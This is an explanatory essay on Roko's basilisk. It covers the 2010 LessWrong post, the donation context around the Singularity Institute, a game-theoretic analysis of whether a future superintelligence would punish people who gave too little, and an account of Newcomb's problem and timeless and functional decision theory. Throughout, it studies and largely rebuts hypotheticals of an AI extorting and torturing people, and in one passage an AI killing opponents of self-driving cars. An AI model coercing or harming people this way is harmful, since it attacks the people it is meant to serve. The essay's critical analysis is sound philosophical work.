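# Roko's basilisk: the argument that a future superintelligence would punish donors who gave too little

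## The 2010 argument about donors and a future superintelligence

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for something they failed to do before it existed. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The blog's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on how to give a very capable AI safe goals. Roko argued that a future AI would punish people because it was benevolent. It would punish only people who knew that humanity might destroy itself and could have given money to prevent this, but kept some of the money back.

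A commenter compared Roko's idea to the "Basilisk" image in David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT". In legend, a basilisk is a reptile whose glance kills. According to RationalWiki's openly mocking article *Roko's basilisk*, another user first used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The name suits Roko's suggestion that people who think about the threat become more likely targets of it.

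### What LessWrong's readers already had in mind

Roko wrote for readers who already knew certain terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The singularity, in Roko's usage, is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, gets better at doing so, and becomes far more capable than humans. A positive singularity is one that turns out well for people. It might produce a singleton, a single superintelligent agent that controls the world's future.

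How such an agent would use its control depends on its goals. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This was meant to leave room for moral progress instead of fixing one generation's morality in a machine. Yudkowsky has since described CEV as obsolete as of 2004, but RationalWiki's editors note that people were still discussing it as a live plan in 2010, and Roko directed his argument at it.

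The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had founded and which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped to build an AI of this kind and depended on donations. In the summer after Roko's post, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) announced that a group of backers would match every donation dollar for dollar up to that sum, to pay for the Institute's research and yearly conference. People at the Institute made large claims about what a donation could do. RationalWiki cites a talk that put the return at about eight lives saved per dollar. A donor who believed anything close to that figure would find it hard to justify spending money on small pleasures such as a restaurant meal. Luke Muehlhauser objected that critics had taken the figure out of context, and Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute, said in January 2014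 that her own estimate had fallen since 2009, though she still thought it high.

In decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. LessWrong's wiki page on the basilisk describes CDT as the most popular theory among specialists. Because no act has consequences in the past, a singleton that followed CDT would see no use in punishing anyone for a gift they withheld decades earlier. The punishment could not change how the money was spent and would only use up resources.

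Roko's argument relies on an acausal connection between two decisions, meaning a connection that does not depend on one decision causing the other. Two pocket calculators of the same make, one in Oslo and one in Lima, are connected in a similar way when they receive the same sum. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who reads the Oslo display knows what the Lima display shows. According to some theories of rational choice, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent should take such connections into account when it chooses.

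### The strain on people who give

The "altruist's burden" in the title refers to a post from the day before, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. In it, Roko (2010) asked why so few people give large sums to the charities that do the most good, and answered with public choice theory, which explains why small groups with much at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. A tariff, for instance, may enrich a few producers while costing each of millions of buyers very little, so only the producers lobby.

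Roko thought that people are also punished for giving generously. Markets pay people for producing what others value, but charity has no such mechanism. A donor who gives heavily takes time and money from a concentrated interest (friends, partners, children) and spreads a tiny benefit over billions of strangers. The people close to the donor have good reason to retaliate, and they do so by treating him as odd or declining to marry him. The strangers are a diffuse interest, which Roko said "just ignores you".

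Roko's evidence was mostly personal. He had suffered in his own family and among his friends, and he knew of someone "vitally important in the existential risks movement" whose partner had pressed them to be less involved for the sake of the relationship. He added that believing the world is in grave danger, when only a select few understand this, makes a person feel like a member of a cult. He also cited psychological experiments. In one, men primed with romantic thoughts spent more on conspicuous luxuries but not on necessities, while thoughts of mating made women help more in public but not in private. Roko considered these studies only a small amount of evidence, which seems right, since none of them looked at how families treat donors. In RationalWiki's retelling, several of the Institute's donors faced threats of abandonment over the couple's money, but Roko mentioned only one person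 and did not mention money, as RationalWiki acknowledges in a footnote on the same page.

Among the commenters who objected, one argued that friends and partners want attention and would resent an expensive hobby as much as altruism, and thought that an unhappy donor could look for other company. In a later edit, Roko agreed that someone who gives perhaps 5 per cent of disposable income to an efficient, non-futurist charity can do very well personally. But he maintained that the amount best for the donor differs from the amount best for the world, which he put at "almost everything".

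In the same thread, a critic asked why the Institute needed donations when Yudkowsky could develop his ideas around a day job or at a university. The critic compared him to an Einstein who sets up a Relativity Foundation and then publishes no rigorous results for ten years. Yudkowsky replied that he could not do two jobs well. Others answered that the Institute would eventually support at least ten full-time researchers, who would need salaries and a building, and that universities reward little of the relevant work. The critic still disagreed, arguing that money does not limit the rate of mathematical breakthroughs. If that is correct, a future AI would have gained almost nothing from larger gifts to the Institute, and so would have little reason to punish small donors.

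### The argument of 23 July

The 2010 post looks like an answer to the post on public choice. Humanity at large cannot reward people who give generously or punish those who don't, but a singleton acting on its behalf could. In the core passage, which LessWrong's wiki page reproduces, Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that the singleton left by a positive singularity "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income to the cause. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that one may have no reason to perform when the time comes. Roko argued that the prospect of punishment would lead people to donate more, which would reduce existential risk and so raise the chances of a positive singularity. He wrote that this "seems to be" what CEV might do if it were an acausal decision-maker.

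The quoted passage mentions only the odds of success, but later accounts often give the singleton a slightly different motive. On LessWrong's page, it wants to exist as soon as possible. RationalWiki's editors explain that more than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent AI could have saved many of them had it arrived earlier. A singleton that exists already knows that the effort to create it succeeded, so better odds matter to it only if it judges its conduct from a standpoint before the outcome was settled. An earlier arrival would be valuable even in hindsight, if anything the singleton did could bring it about.

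Roko was also vague about who would suffer. Taken literally, his condition covers nearly everyone who had heard of existential risk, because a day earlier he had written that he knew of nobody who gave even 99.5 per cent of their disposable income to any charity. But he then guessed that the world after the singularity might be "a living hell" for a large share of those now working to reduce existential risk, "say, the least generous half". On that reading the standard is relative, and a donor could escape by giving more than the others. People who ignored the problem would enjoy a life of fun and plenty. Roko called this unjust, but said it was the kind of injustice that a utilitarian, who counts only the total of good and bad consequences, would commit.

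The post became notorious for its claim about people who have thought about the threat. A donor might reason that the singleton would punish people who give too little, and so give more. Roko wrote that the singleton is even more likely to want to punish someone who reasons this way. As with any deterrent, the threat can only influence people who know about it, and since nobody delivers this one, donors have to work out for themselves what the singleton would do. LessWrong's page explains the point in terms of simulation, saying that people who have considered the argument are more likely to be able to run a rough model of the AI in their heads. If so, reading the post could move someone from the safe group into the threatened one.

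Roko anticipated the objection that nobody could take the idea seriously enough to act on it. He reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had worried about it to the point of "terrible nightmares". This shows that the idea could frighten at least one well-informed person, but not whether fear made that person donate more, which is the effect the argument depends on.

Roko drew on earlier ideas. In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong suggested on LessWrong that a person threatened by an AI might already be one of its simulations, a possibility Roko left out. In March Armstrong introduced acausal blackmail, an idea he took from a decision theory workshop at the Institute. The threatener sends no message, and the threat can work only because the victim predicts it. According to RationalWiki, people at the Institute were discussing something like the basilisk among themselves by July,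 and Roko was an intern there.

### The lottery ticket

Roko also offered threatened donors a way out, which the second half of his title refers to. This escape depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett III pioneered in 1957. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that, under this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each on its own branch of a constantly dividing universe. A gambler who buys a ticket in a lottery decided by such a measurement therefore wins on some branch.

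In the trick, as RationalWiki's page describes it, the donor buys a lottery ticket after firmly resolving to give all the winnings to AI research. On some branch, a version of the donor wins and donates a fortune. This is meant to fulfil the donor's side of the bargain with the singleton for the price of a ticket. It would also relieve the altruist's burden, because on nearly every branch the donor keeps an ordinary income and has no large donation to justify to family. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

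The scheme requires a draw that depends on a quantum event, such as which of several atoms decays first, because in an ordinary draw the same ticket may lose on practically every branch. A larger weakness is the expected return. A one-dollar ticket with one chance in ten million of winning five million dollars yields 50 cents for the cause when the branches are weighted by probability, while giving the dollar directly yields a dollar on every branch. The ticket does better only if one enormous donation on a few branches achieves more than small donations on all of them, which is conceivable for a project that cannot start without a large sum. A singleton on a losing branch would also have to credit the donor for money that arrived on a branch it can never reach. If it cared about results on its own branch, it would see only that the donor had spent a dollar on a lottery ticket.

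### A case against CEV

Most people have encountered a different form of the argument. *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, an article in The Conversation, asks whether we should help create an all-powerful AI that might punish us for eternity if we don't. LessWrong's page opens with an agent that would torture anyone who imagined it and did not work to create it. RationalWiki's editors present the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God because the possible punishment is so great. They summarize it as suggesting that people should adopt certain beliefs about the singularity or pay for the AI's development. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so few readers could check these versions against the original.

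They differ from it on two points, the first of which is who gets punished. Roko's singleton punishes potential donors who knew about existential risk and gave too little, so a person who had never heard of the subject would not be punished, however little they did for AI. The core passage also refers to existential risk in general. Read literally, it would make a donor who gave everything to prevent a pandemic as safe as one who gave everything to the Singularity Institute.

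Roko meant his argument as a case against CEV, the proposed goal for a friendly AI, not as an appeal for donations. In the comments he said that his reasoning was grounds to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring an angry mob to the Institute's gates than a stream of donations, Roko agreed and sided with the mob. LessWrong's page describes his conclusion as a warning never to build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values, because such an AI would, paradoxically, work against human values. It adds that RationalWiki's editors mistook an attack on Yudkowsky's programme for an advertisement, although their page quotes Roko's remark about replacing CEV.

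The two readings are easy to confuse because both accept that if people build an AI that follows CEV, it will punish donors who gave too little. Someone who assumes that this AI will be built will conclude that they had better donate enough, while someone who still has a say in what gets built can conclude that it should be a different AI. Roko drew the second conclusion, and offered the lottery ticket to donors in case the designers did not listen.

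### The premises

Roko argued informally, and the quoted passage compresses most of his reasoning into two sentences. Written out in full, the argument for paying has six premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. Motive. A singleton that follows CEV would judge that the extra donations are worth the suffering it inflicts on donors who gave too little. This is a claim about values as well as about costs, since humanity's considered wishes might rule out such punishment whatever it achieved.

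2. Link between decisions. Whether the singleton punishes can make a difference to what a donor decides long before the singleton exists. No causal path runs backwards in time, so the connection has to be acausal.

3. Commitment. The singleton really would carry out the punishment. By then the donations lie in the past, and it could let everyone off at no cost to itself.

4. Compliance. Donors who foresee the threat respond by giving more. If they would refuse, or would turn against the whole project, the singleton has nothing to gain from committing itself.

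5. Knowledge. A donor in 2010 can predict the singleton's conduct well enough for that conduct to influence the donor's choice. The singleton, for its part, can find out what the donor knew and gave, and can reach the donor, or a copy whose suffering the donor cares about.

6. Probability. A singleton with exactly these goals and this policy is likely enough to justify changing one's life, even after allowing for other possible AIs that might punish the opposite behaviour. When a commenter in the original thread thought one in a billion too high, Roko replied that with 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake even a chance that small could be worth acting on. A donor needs this premise before giving away an income. The designer whom Roko hoped to persuade needs it less, because the designer is asking what an AI that follows CEV would do once somebody has built it.

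## What a benevolent superintelligence would gain and lose by punishing

Roko's argument works only if an AI that cares about people has a reason to hurt some of them. Whether it does depends on when it considers the question. While a donor is still deciding what to do with the money, the threat of punishment could persuade them to give more, and the benefit of the extra donations might outweigh the suffering. Once the donor has spent the money on something else, punishing them would cause suffering without increasing donations.

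### Before the donor chooses

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each donor whom the threat moves to give everything is worth 100 to the singleton, and that each punishment costs it 40. Both figures measure good and bad by the singleton's own values. The 40 is therefore mostly the victim's pain, which a benevolent agent counts as a loss, plus whatever resources the punishment uses up. Call the first figure V and the second C, and let q be the share of donors who comply. The singleton punishes all the others. On average, each donor then brings it

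qV − (1 − q)C

The threat is worth making if this is more than zero, which happens when q exceeds C/(V + C), here 40/140 or about 0.29. If three donors in ten comply, the donations add 30 per donor and the punishments subtract 28, leaving the singleton 2 ahead. A threat that everyone obeyed would bring in the full 100 and hurt nobody, but the punishments subtract more as more people defy it.

Nobody knows the real values of V, C and q, but the formula shows how the severity of the punishment matters. If C rises to 100, half the donors must comply before the threat does more good than harm, and if it rises to 900, nine in ten must. A harsher punishment may frighten more people into complying, but the share who comply can never exceed one, while the suffering has no upper limit. The eternal torture of the popular retellings would therefore be a poor choice for a singleton that minds suffering,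 because torturing a single donor who defied it would do more harm than all the other donations could do good.

The singleton would also have to decide whom to threaten. Roko's condition covers everyone who knew about existential risk, but only people who have worked out the threat can respond to it. Suppose that ten of a hundred potential donors have worked it out, and that three of them comply, making donations worth 300. Punishing the other 97 would cause a loss of 3,880, for a net loss of 3,580, but punishing only the seven who foresaw the threat and defied it would reduce the loss to 280 and leave a net gain of 20. This helps make sense of Roko's remark that the singleton would be keener to punish people who had thought about being punished.

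Roko's standard of 100 per cent of disposable income also looks badly chosen. A donor who raises their giving from 5 per cent to 50 would still be punished despite doing much of what the singleton wants, so anyone unwilling to give everything may as well give nothing extra. If the singleton instead punished the least generous half, as Roko also suggested, every additional dollar would improve a donor's chances. But half of the donors would always suffer, however generous they all became, which is an average loss of 20 per donor if C is 40.

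So far the threat has been compared only with doing nothing, but a benevolent singleton could also promise rewards. According to RationalWiki, Roko's post did not suggest any, though other people have. In the illustration, a reward that persuaded only one donor in ten would bring in 10 per donor without hurting anyone, compared with 2 for a threat that persuaded three in ten. An AI that wants people to be happy would also lose little by giving rewards. But it would have trouble finding something to offer. Roko expected a life of fun and plenty even for people who had ignored the problem, and if everyone gets that, a donor can hope for little more. To make the reward worth having, the singleton would have to withhold the good life from people who gave too little, which would amount to punishing them.

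Another doubt concerns V, the value of one person's money. The science fiction writer Charles Stross objected in 2013 that if a superintelligence develops by repeatedly improving a much simpler "seed" program, present-day humans contribute to its existence only very indirectly. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not having had the foresight to remain childless. The comparison works well against the idea that donors deserve to suffer but is weaker against deterrence, because a small contribution early in a long process can have a large effect, and the singleton would care about the size of that effect, not the number of steps in between. Still, if nobody can trace a gift's effect, it is hard to justify setting V at 100 or any other figure.

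### Donors who turn against the project

So far the donors who defy the threat have simply kept their money. Some might do worse. Suppose that 30 per cent comply as before, but that another 20 per cent are so appalled that they start working against the project, and that each of them sets it back by 100. The singleton punishes these opponents along with the half who do nothing. Per donor, the result is now

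0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 30 − 28 − 20 = −18

With a fifth of donors in opposition, the gain of 2 becomes a loss of 18, and compliance would have to exceed 43 per cent, instead of 29, for the threat to produce a net gain. Two opponents in every hundred donors would have been enough to eliminate the original gain.

The setback of 100 per opponent is as arbitrary as the other figures, and it may be too low. An opponent's influence, unlike a donor's gift, isn't limited by their money, so one who persuades a government to ban the research, or a few leading researchers to abandon it, could undo the work of many donors. But most people who dislike a cause just stay away from it, and then the singleton's only loss is the suffering it has promised to inflict on them.

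Roko himself is the most telling example. He took the threat more seriously than almost anyone, and he sided with the imagined mob at the Institute's gates. The quarrel over the deletion of his post also provides some evidence. RationalWiki's editors quote a LessWrong user who wrote in September 2010 that they were no longer sure they wanted to keep helping the Institute, whose people had come to seem like "scary-cult-like-weirdos". The editors also report that a poster threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time the moderators censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and so make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. Both protests were about censorship, so they are weak evidence of how donors would react to a punishing AI. But they came from the small circle of people Roko had in mind, some of whom evidently reacted to pressure with hostility.

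### After the donor has chosen

The singleton now exists, and the donor spent the money on restaurant meals decades ago. The singleton would lose 40 by punishing the donor and gain nothing. RationalWiki notes that the usual purposes of punishment, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, no longer seem to apply, so the AI appears to be acting out of revenge. Many of the first commenters on LessWrong made the same objection, and in 2014 Yudkowsky called it the most blatant obstacle to the idea.

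Game theory makes the objection precise. In a game between one donor and one singleton, suppose the donor loses 10 by giving and 50 by being punished.

| What happens | Donor | Singleton |
|---|---|---|
| The donor gives everything | −10 | +100 |
| The donor keeps the money and the singleton punishes | −50 | −40 |
| The donor keeps the money and the singleton does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working towards the first. The singleton decides last, and only if the donor has kept the money. Punishing leaves the singleton at −40 and doing nothing leaves it at 0, so a singleton that follows CDT does nothing. The donor can predict this, and so expects 0 from keeping the money and −10 from giving it away. The donor therefore keeps the money, and the threat has no effect.

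In another pair of strategies that looks stable, the singleton adopts the rule "punish anyone who keeps the money", and the donor gives. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A donor who kept the money would drop from −10 to −50, and the singleton loses nothing by having the rule because it never has to carry it out. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. However, this one depends on a threat that the singleton would not carry out if the donor kept the money.

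In 1965, the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to exclude equilibria of this kind. A subgame is the part of a game that remains to be played from some decision onwards. Selten required the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players expect never to reach. An equilibrium that meets this requirement is called subgame perfect. In Roko's case, the subgame after a refusal is a single choice by the singleton between punishing (−40) and doing nothing (0). Punishing is worse for the singleton, so the equilibrium in which the donor gives out of fear is not subgame perfect. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one in which the donor keeps the money and the singleton does nothing.

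A donor who knows that the singleton follows CDT and has these values therefore has no reason to fear punishment. With the figures in the table, a donor who was unsure about either point would do better to give if they thought there was more than a 20% chance that the singleton would punish. The singleton would like donors to believe the threat even if it intended to punish none of them. If three in ten still complied, it would collect 30 per donor instead of 2. But a donor who could predict the singleton's reasoning could predict this plan too.

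Human courts also punish people for acts that nobody can undo, but they have a reason to, because punishment can deter other potential offenders. Selten studied this kind of deterrence in 1978, using a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of twenty towns in turn. A price war against the first competitor costs the store money but might scare off the rest. Backward induction implies that the store should never fight. It has no reason to fight in the last town, where there is nobody left to deter, so fighting in the nineteenth can't deter the last competitor, and so on back to the first town. Selten admitted that in the store's place he would fight anyway, at least until near the end. Even if he is right, his approach wouldn't help Roko's singleton, which is in the same position as the store in the last town. Every donor it might have wanted to influence had already chosen before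 it could punish anyone.

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle in which an intention is useful but acting on it is not. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness and no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, before the time to drink, and the person may then change their mind. By the afternoon, drinking would bring only the illness, and anyone who foresees this may be unable to form the intention. The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence, where a state gains from being ready to retaliate but nothing from retaliating once the missiles have landed. Roko's singleton is in a worse position than the state or the person offered the money, because both exist early enough to form an intention before the benefit is due. For the argument to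 escape this objection, something would have to bind the singleton to a punishment it later has no reason to inflict.

### Whether human values allow it

Yudkowsky objects more directly that Roko got the AI's character wrong. In a reply that *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, he put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it to exist at "~0". He added that if he had ever expected a particular design to do so, "I would just build a different AI instead". He uses "friendly AI" to mean one that preserves human values. Most people detest torture and extortion, so an AI that practised them would have failed to do what its builders wanted.

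This shows that such an AI would not deserve the name "friendly", but Roko's claim was about CEV, a procedure that could produce a result its author did not expect. The result might be a strict utilitarianism in which only totals matter. Suppose the fear of punishment among a thousand donors led to the singleton being created one day sooner, which prevented some 150,000 deaths. Even if it then punished all thousand donors, 150 deaths would have been prevented for each one punished. Someone who only adds up lives and suffering could accept that trade unless each punishment was worse than 150 deaths.

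Yudkowsky's own ethics seem to leave room for such bargains. In 2007 he asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, and he thought the torture was obviously the better choice. He thought people chose the specks mainly because they can't feel the difference between large numbers. A LessWrong user later pressed a defender of friendly AI on whether they would torture a hundred people if that were the only way to stop an AI from turning everything within reach into paperclips. Many people who reject utilitarianism would probably agree to that.

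In both of these examples, though, the torture causes the good result, by keeping dust out of people's eyes or stopping the paperclip machine. Roko's singleton tortures people after the donations have arrived or failed to arrive, so a utilitarian who judges each act by what it causes would see one more person in pain and no lives saved. Roko's description of the punishment as "oh-so-very utilitarian" fits only a utilitarian who also considers acausal connections, as Roko assumed CEV would.

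It is also doubtful that CEV would be utilitarian. Yudkowsky gave weight to the points on which people's extrapolated wishes would converge, and people's present wishes do not converge on maximizing total welfare. RationalWiki cites Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the torture of one child, and notes that most readers do not regard it as their ideal society. Better-informed people might lose that reaction if it is the same sort of mistake that Yudkowsky sees in the case of the dust specks. But CEV would endorse Roko's policy only if nearly everyone lost it, including the donors who would suffer under the policy.

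Human values might support punishment for another reason, since many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if no good comes of it. A singleton that shared this belief would count the punishment as a gain, and the backward induction above would no longer rule out punishing the donor. But retribution would be unlikely to single out the people Roko had in mind. People usually blame whoever creates a danger to the world. Few would blame someone who gave a third of their income to prevent it while excusing a neighbour who never thought about it.

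The appeal to lives saved has another weakness if the donors die before the singleton arrives. To punish them, it would have to recreate them, or at least make copies that count as the same people. RationalWiki points out that an AI with this power could presumably also bring back the people it had come too late to save. Death before the singularity would then be a delay instead of a final loss, and arriving a day earlier would be less valuable. A defender of the argument can answer that some donors will still be alive, or that only people who left extensive records can be recreated. The defender can also cite the risk of extinction, because if humanity dies out before anyone builds a friendly AI, nobody will be there to bring anyone back. But that reply relies on the motive in Roko's original passage, better odds of a positive singularity, which an AI that already exists can no longer improve.

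Yudkowsky's remark about building a different AI raises a risk that the calculation with V and C left out. If the designers of an AI learn that it would torture their own supporters, they can drop the design, and the singleton that would have benefited never exists. The threat only works if donors can foresee the punishment, and the people who write an AI's goals should be better able to foresee its conduct than donors are. A policy obvious enough to frighten donors is therefore likely to alarm the designers too. They might still go ahead if they felt safe themselves or feared that a rival would finish something worse first, so this risk makes a punishing AI less likely but not impossible.

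### What remains of the case against CEV

Yudkowsky and Roko agree that nobody should build a punishing AI, but they disagree about whether CEV would produce one. Roko can still argue that nobody has carried out the extrapolation and that its result could be a utilitarianism harsh enough to sacrifice a few people for the many. Designers take a real risk if they hand control of the future to such a procedure before they know its outcome. But to conclude that the AI would punish donors, Roko also needs the acausal connection, enough donors who would give in, and very few who would rebel.

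A thought experiment about road deaths is a more convincing warning against utilitarian AI than Roko's story about donors, because it needs fewer assumptions. About 1.25 million people die on the world's roads each year. Suppose a utilitarian AI could halve that number with self-driving cars, but many people opposed the cars because they would occasionally kill someone who would otherwise have lived. An AI that counted only total lives could kill 100,000 opponents a year to get the system adopted and still save about half a million lives a year overall. The deaths it prevents lie in the future, so it has an ordinary causal reason to act, and backward induction doesn't protect its victims.

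Neither example proves that utilitarianism is false, since a person can dislike the prospect of being sacrificed and still believe that the sacrifice would be right. But the examples are a reason not to give a powerful AI a utilitarian goal, which is all Roko needed. His remedy was too narrow, because a ban on negative incentives against people who reduce existential risk would protect donors but not the opponents of the self-driving cars.

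## How a decision in the future could bear on a decision today

A superintelligence that treats the past as fixed gains nothing by punishing a donor who gave too little. Roko's argument works only if the superintelligence can treat the donor's choice, made decades earlier, as depending in some way on its own choice. Philosophers have argued about this kind of dependence since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb.

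### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. Before she arrived, a predictor studied her and put the million in box B only if it expected her to leave box A. The predictor has since gone away. In earlier games it was right 99 per cent of the time.

Players who take only box B win an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Players who take both boxes win $1,001,000 in the one game in a hundred where the predictor is wrong and $1,000 in the others, for an average of $11,000. More generally, if the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxers average 1,000,000r dollars and two-boxers average 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r. These averages are equal when r is 0.5005, so one-boxers win more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the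 time.

The argument for taking both boxes is still very strong. When the player chooses, the million is either in box B or not, and her choice can't change that. If it is there, taking both boxes brings her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 either way, so decision theorists say it dominates taking only box B. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, adds a friend who can see into the back of box B but cannot signal to the player. If the friend wants her to be richer, the friend will hope she takes both boxes, whatever is in box B.

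Two-boxers can also explain why one-boxers end up richer on average. Two-boxers nearly always have to choose between $1,000 and nothing, and they take the $1,000, whereas one-boxers nearly always have to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they take the smaller sum. On this view, the predictor offers better options to people who will choose badly, much as someone might pay a million dollars to anyone who believed the sky was green. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31 per cent favoured two boxes, 21 per cent favoured one box, and nearly half gave some other answer.

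A medical example seems to support the two-boxers. Suppose that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than others, but only because a certain gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Chewing gum protects people slightly. In Yudkowsky's figures, 89 per cent of carriers who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of carriers who don't. Among non-carriers, the rates are 8 and 11 per cent. Choosing to chew gum is evidence of having the gene, but giving it up would be a mistake because it would only raise the risk. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act one would be gladdest to learn one had chosen, appears to recommend giving up gum, as well as taking one box. If the money in box B is as fixed as the gene, leaving box A behind looks like the same mistake.

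The two cases differ, however, in what a follower of CDT would do beforehand. She would bind herself to taking one box before the predictor studied her, because this would cause it to fill box B. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoiding gum, since doing so could not change the gene. Unlike the gene's effects, the predictor's behaviour depends on how she will decide. The dispute is about whether this dependence still matters once the predictor has gone, if she never had the chance to bind herself.

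### Two copies in separate rooms

A copy of the player can replace the predictor in Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the million in box B. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

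An agent who follows CDT defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. Their reasoning compares the two moves while holding the other player's move fixed, so it relies on outcomes in which one twin defects and the other cooperates. Exact copies can never reach those outcomes, and they are far better off both cooperating than both defecting. The complaint about rewarding irrationality is also less convincing here, since nobody has set out to reward anyone.

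A causal decision theorist can reply that the twins match because they have a common origin, just as gum and abscesses go together because of a gene. Yudkowsky's answer uses two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected every part of both machines but hasn't worked out the product, and knows only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each number a 50 per cent chance of appearing on each display. Yet she would be foolish to bet that the displays will differ, even at generous odds.

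If the common origin were the whole explanation, then once she knew everything about both machines, she would learn nothing more about one display from seeing the other. This is true of two dice if she already knows everything about how each will be thrown. With the calculators, she still doesn't know the answer to the calculation, and she could learn it from either display. Yudkowsky therefore adds the answer to his diagram of what depends on what, with an arrow to each display. He cautions that numbers do not physically act on matter. The added item represents someone's ignorance of a calculation, and including it makes her predictions correct.

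### Choosing the output of a computation

A TDT agent treats its own decisions the same way. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a mind that runs on a computer. At 7 a.m., experimenters copy Andy and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. They fill box B only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m., Andy himself has to choose.

Andy treats his choice as the output of a computation whose result he does not yet know, and asks what depends on that output. His own action does, and so does the copy's, because both run the same computation. The contents of box B also depend on it, through the copy. If the output is "both boxes", then the copy took both, box B is empty, and Andy will get $1,000. If the output is "only box B", then the copy took only box B, and the million is in it. Andy therefore takes only box B, as his copy did an hour earlier.

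The predictor can work out Andy's choice without an exact copy of him. As a schoolboy, Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time, and a predictor might find a similar shortcut. It could also simulate Andy in many rooms with walls of different colours. If 999 in every thousand simulated Andys took one box, the real one probably would too, whatever colour his walls were. A less accurate prediction weakens the connection between the prediction and the choice but doesn't remove it. Roko's argument depends on this weaker connection, because no donor could simulate a superintelligence in their head.

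FDT, the later version of the theory, expresses the idea as a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

The letter a is an act the agent could take, and argmax<sub>a</sub> means "the act that makes the following expression largest". V is the value of the outcome to the agent, and E is the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given". P is the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and x is what the agent has observed. G is a graph with an arrow wherever one thing depends on another, causally or logically.

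The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value and updates only what lies downstream of it in the graph. On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model, representing what this same procedure returns when it runs on beliefs P, graph G and observations x. On the left-hand side, it is the act that the procedure actually returns. The agent can include the variable in its model before knowing its value, just as someone can write "678 × 987" before working it out.

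The corresponding rule for CDT replaces the variable inside "do" with the agent's physical act:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E( V | do( Act = a ), Obs = x )

"Obs = x" means that the agent takes its observations as given, and here the graph G contains only causal arrows. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows lead from the act to the payout but not back to the prediction, so the probability p that box B is full is the same for both acts. A follower of CDT therefore expects 1,000,000p dollars from taking one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 from taking two. A follower of FDT sets the output of her decision procedure, and the prediction depends on that output. The probability that box B is full is then 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes two, which gives the $990,000 and $11,000 calculated earlier.

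Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in the graph subjunctive dependence, which is narrower than correlation. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The gene is like the colour, since it does not compute anyone's decision. A follower of FDT can therefore take one box and still chew the gum.

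### Choosing a policy before looking

Unlike Newcomb's player, Roko's singleton can look up what the donor gave, as if box B were already open. Gary Drescher devised a matching version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only if it expects the player to leave box A behind on seeing that box B is full. When the player sees the million in box B, a follower of CDT takes both boxes. So does a follower of evidential decision theory, because the choice gives no further evidence about what box B contains. A follower of FDT takes only box B and leaves the $1,000 in box A.

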